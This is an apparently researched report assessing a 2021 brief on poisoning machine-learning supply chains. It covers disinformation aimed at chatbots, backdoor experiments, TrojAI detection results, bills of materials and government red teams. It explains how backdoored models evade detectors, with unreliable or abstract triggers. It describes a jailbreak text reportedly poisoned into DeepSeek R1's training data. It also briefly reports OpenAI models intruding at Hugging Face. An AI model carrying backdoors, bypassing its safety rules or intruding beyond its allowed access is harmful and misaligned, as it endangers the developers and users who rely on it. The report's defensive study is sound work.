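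A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten major chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of the 450 answers.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. The references appeared mainly in answers about obscure subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers saw little sign of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information.

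The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies asked different questions and NewsGuard's included some that invited a bad answer. Neither study shows that the network changed what a model had learned. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat an article that appeared long after their training ended. A better test would ask the same models the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claims largely disappeared, the problem would be in the search results, and the company could fix it by excluding the sites.

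The Pravda network's task, even with millions of articles, is very different from the one Souly and colleagues accomplished with 250 documents. They taught models to respond to a trigger that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data contradicted the poisoned documents. An article that makes a false claim about the war in Ukraine is contradicted by a great many accurate ones. The Pravda network may well be an attempt at data poisoning, but the published evidence doesn't show that it has worked.

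### The forecast and the record

Lohn called poison in the well inevitable, and he was right about malicious code in libraries. Attackers have targeted the sources of machine learning software, and the damage has spread to people who had never heard of the component at fault. The route from Trivy to LiteLLM to a Cursor plugin is a real example of what his brief illustrated with an imaginary application.

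Lohn was less accurate about who would carry out such attacks and why. His argument leads up to the intelligence services of China and Russia, but the people charged over the TeamPCP attacks are two men in their early twenties. The intruders at Hugging Face were models from OpenAI, an American company, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The attackers in the LiteLLM cases and in the case JFrog found on Hugging Face were trying to steal credentials. Lohn's older cases were a better guide to motive than his conclusion, because the SSH Decorator and event-stream attackers had also stolen credentials.

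The attacks on LiteLLM were discovered within hours, whereas the intruders at Juniper went unnoticed for two years. Luck played a part, since the March code might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not crashed the machine at FutureSearch. The comparison also favours the defenders because it leaves out any attacks that nobody has noticed.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted a backdoor in a widely used model. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a dormant backdoor in a model's weights does nothing that people could notice. A similar lack of confirmed cases would be fairly reassuring for software libraries, because malicious code has to do something on the victim's computer that people can notice, such as sending data to a strange address.

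The attackers' incentives are better evidence that such backdoors are rare, at least among criminals. The thief who attacked LiteLLM in October was trying stolen logins the same day. Someone who plants a backdoor has to wait for a victim to adopt the model, hope that fine-tuning does not weaken the hidden behaviour, and then get the trigger into the model's input. An intelligence service with a particular target might accept that delay, but it could also steal credentials instead.

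## What did the report ask of governments, and how was it received?

Lohn expected foreign intelligence services to attack the shared resources of machine learning, and he addressed his ten recommendations to the American officials who would have to respond to the attacks. The first five would help the government understand the risk, and the other five would reduce it.

| Aim | Recommendation | Lohn's reason |
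|---|---|---|
| Understand | Keep funding research into new attacks | It is better to know of a weakness before an attack, even without a fix |
| Understand | Place specialist staff in the White House, Pentagon purchasing offices and intelligence agencies | Warnings help only if they reach the right people in time |
| Understand | Track who makes and distributes shared resources | The threat largely depends on who controls them |
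| Understand | List the most critical components | Engineers don't have time to examine everything |
| Understand | Keep a repository of known-good versions | Developers need a source they can trust |
| Reduce | Run competitions to detect attacks | Competitions have often driven progress in machine learning |
| Reduce | Set up red teams, which attack systems in order to test them | Few existing red teams know much about AI |
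| Reduce | Pay for basic clean-up work | Industry and charities fund some, but not necessarily what national security needs |
| Reduce | Agree which targets are off-limits | Agreement may deter some attacks and justify a strong response to others |
| Reduce | Stay dominant in making and distributing resources | Resources are then more likely to be trustworthy |

### The list and the repository

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would together list the datasets, models and libraries that their critical systems use most often, so that engineers could check those first. Lohn thought this would be easier if every project kept a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, and extended it to datasets and models. He did not discuss who should be allowed to see the agencies' list, although an attacker could use it to choose what to poison.

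Lohn considered the repository even more important. Researchers would score each resource by how confident they were in its security and reliability, as Google already did for its own projects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the guidelines. Failing that, a list of critical components with their hashes would at least let developers check that their copies were genuine.

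A repository would work well for libraries. PyPI withdrew the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 within hours, so a developer who installed only reviewed versions would almost certainly have avoided them. A repository would work less well for models, because reviewers have no reliable way to confirm that a model has no backdoor. It would also be a tempting target, because anyone who corrupted it would reach the most careful users.

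### From the brief to Congress

WIRED covered the brief in a July 2021 article. According to CSET, Lohn discussed the weaknesses of AI systems, especially the Pentagon's, for the article. On 11 May 2022, he presented a shorter version of the argument to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee.

In that testimony, *Securing the Digital Commons*, Lohn (2022) repeated four of his requests. He wanted trusted versions of AI resources, which NIST or the National AI Research Resource might provide. He asked for money for clean-up work and audits, which attract few volunteers. He wanted AI specialists on the government's red teams and on the blue teams that defend against them. He also asked for the list of critical components, this time covering the whole government and ranking AI systems as well as the resources used to build them.

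He left out the competitions, the specialist staff, the tracking of who makes what, and the talks on off-limits targets. He also no longer recommended dominance, though he still warned about China's efforts to produce and host AI resources. He presented the four requests as things Congress could do "now", so the omissions don't necessarily mean he had changed his mind.

Lohn told the subcommittees that there was "no good way to know" whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. According to CSET, The Wall Street Journal included that part of his testimony in its excerpts from the hearing. The government was already funding a large test of that claim.

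### Competitions to detect backdoors

Lohn wanted other agencies to copy and expand TrojAI, a competition for detecting supply-chain attacks in pretrained models run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. It was the only such competition he had found, and it used only the simplest image models when he wrote. IARPA had announced the programme in February 2019, so his brief did not inspire it.

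*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains how it worked. NIST and its partners prepared collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, which the programme called trojans. Competing teams practised on some of these collections, then submitted detection software. The testers ran the software on models the teams had never seen and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

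IARPA extended the programme in 2022. The second phase covered more kinds of AI, eventually including large language models, and also looked for ways to remove backdoors. The same year, a separate contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used backdoors designed to be hard to detect. Entrants greatly improved on strong existing methods, according to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). So this recommendation counts as adopted, though the timing doesn't show that Lohn had any influence.

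The TrojAI teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has similar ones for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the input that would set off a backdoor. It needs far more computing but was probably more successful, especially as the models got bigger.

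Reese and colleagues measured detectors for language models by the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and four teams achieved a perfect 1.0 in a 2024 round. But the triggers in that round were fixed strings of text that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing.

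Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, the same change typically worsened detectors' scores by less than 0.05. The result still matters because a backdoor that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

A tester who already has examples of the trigger can do much better. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of 40 language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median score of the best probes was 0.993. Such probes could help someone monitor a model after an attack, but not a developer who has just downloaded a model.

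False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too. No team could guarantee that it had completely removed a backdoor without damaging the model.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores are consistent with this. They consider the worst threats to be triggers made of an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which nobody can find by searching for a string. TrojAI barely explored such triggers and did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. NIST also warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the models in that round. Lohn's statement to Congress was therefore too strong for simple backdoors in small models, but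 it still fairly describes what a developer faces with a large language model from an unknown source.

### Bills of materials

Lohn's proposal to extend bills of materials to datasets and models is now official guidance. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what such a document should contain. The group recommends recording each model's name, version, producer and hash, along with any earlier model the producer fine-tuned to make it. The list also has a section for datasets. The record of earlier models would be especially useful against the danger Lohn described, because if someone found a backdoor in a popular pretrained model, companies could check which of their products descended from it.

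Two months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated the general American guidance from 2021. The new version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, applies to AI as well as other software and adds a hash to the standard entry for each component.

Neither document creates any obligation, and the US government has moved away from mandates. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled two memoranda that had required agencies to obtain security statements from their software suppliers. It called the old system "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), made each agency head responsible for the security of the agency's software.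 SecurityWeek reported that agencies may still use bills of materials but do not have to.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to include a bill of materials in the technical documentation of digital products, as CISA notes. In June 2026 a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed an AI bill of materials detailed enough to show how a newly discovered flaw in software, models or data would affect the Pentagon.

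This recommendation has been partly adopted, since the format exists but American suppliers can generally ignore it. During the LiteLLM attack, an inventory would have let companies check quickly whether any of their software had brought in a malicious release. It would help less against a backdoored model, which would be listed under its correct name and hash.

### Red teams

Lohn wanted AI red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and CISA. He warned that adding data scientists to existing teams would not be enough. The data scientists would have to learn how realistic attackers behave, and would still need experienced hackers to help carry out the attacks.

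In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI, beginning with autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. DARPA wrote in a notice that the security risks of such systems in operation "remain largely unknown", according to The Debrief's *Pentagon Warns AI Warfare Risks Unknown*. Lohn had urged the government to investigate these risks nearly four years earlier. AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* reports that the Army is also developing ways to test its AI.

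In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The law firm Freshfields quotes the requirement that the framework address "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain. The same law sets up a team to assess AI models across the Pentagon, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These measures amount to partial adoption of the report's recommendations, mostly inside the military.

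Five years after Lohn's brief, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, were still asking for government red-team exercises. They propose dividing the work that Lohn wanted to combine. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into an AI company's computers, while private specialists, given access from the start, would try to poison a model on separate test equipment. Banerjee and Aarne think this is more practical than looking for people expert in both. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

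"Poison in the Well" cites as a precedent Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of an organisation that eventually became Cyber Command.

Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that can assign 1,000 people and spend close to $1 billion. They also propose a new research programme to build on TrojAI. Their main concern is the companies that train the most advanced models, whereas Lohn's was the public resources that everyone else uses. But their requests overlap with his enough to suggest that the government had left much of this work undone.

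They also describe a possible real case of someone poisoning public training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. If this is true, one person working alone poisoned the model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence is weaker than for the LiteLLM attacks.

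### Studying attacks while seeking limits on them

Lohn wanted the United States to start an international discussion about the ethics of attacking shared machine learning resources. He suggested beginning with datasets and models for autonomous driving, because sabotaging them would mainly endanger civilians. He also wanted the government to spend more on finding new attacks.

These two aims are compatible in principle. A government can study an attack to defend against it and still promise not to use it, and a red team attacks systems with their owners' permission. But other governments would have to believe the promise, and two of the three agencies where Lohn wanted red teams, the NSA and Cyber Command, also conduct operations against foreign networks. An outsider can't tell whether an attack these agencies discover will be used in a security test or in one of those operations.

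Limits would also be hard to enforce. A backdoor can lie dormant for years, and an anonymous contributor may have planted it. An agreement would deter few attackers who expected to stay anonymous, and it could hardly justify a response if nobody knew who was responsible.

The United States still has a good reason to want such limits. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes how poisoned data could make a targeting system misidentify friendly forces or a logistics system give crucial supplies a low priority. It describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because its armed forces rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Such a country would benefit more than most from a rule that everyone obeys, but it would also be at greater risk if it kept the rule and others didn't.

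### Openness and dominance

Lohn's last recommendation was that the United States should keep its lead by supporting its technology companies and their habit of sharing. He opposed cutting rivals off from American platforms. US sanctions had already forced GitHub to restrict access in some countries, and China had since begun promoting competing sites such as Gitee. If developers started using those sites, China would have another way to tamper with what they downloaded. He compared this with computer chips, where the United States had lost its lead in manufacturing and, as a result, some of its trust in the product.

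In his 2022 testimony, Lohn warned that if adversaries made the most capable models, or merely hosted them, American developers would face "an unwelcome choice between capability and security". By late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese, though American sites such as Hugging Face still distribute them. Lohn's recommendation did not allow for the United States losing its position in making open-weight models while keeping it in distributing them.

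Openness helps the United States lead in platforms but not in open-weight models. It gives foreign developers a reason to stay on American platforms, but it also lets them publish models there that Americans then adopt. An American host cannot vouch for what those developers trained into their models. To lead in open-weight models, American companies would have to give away their best work, but they mostly sell access to it.

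The choice Lohn feared applies mainly to people who need to run a model on their own computers or adapt it freely. The most capable models are still American, so a developer who can use them as an online service gives up nothing in capability. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to investigate the July 2026 breach. The company had just been attacked and knows the risks of shared models better than most, but it evidently found this one acceptable for the job.

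In the December 2025 defence law, Congress chose security on the Pentagon's behalf by banning some Chinese and Russian AI, including DeepSeek by name. AI Law Wiki calls it the first American statute to ban specific foreign AI products. The Pentagon can apply a ban based on origin without having to find a backdoor. But a product's origin is not always obvious, since an American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under a new name. To trace the origin, the Pentagon would need a record of the earlier models behind the product. The G7 group recommends such a record, but its guidance doesn't require suppliers to provide one.
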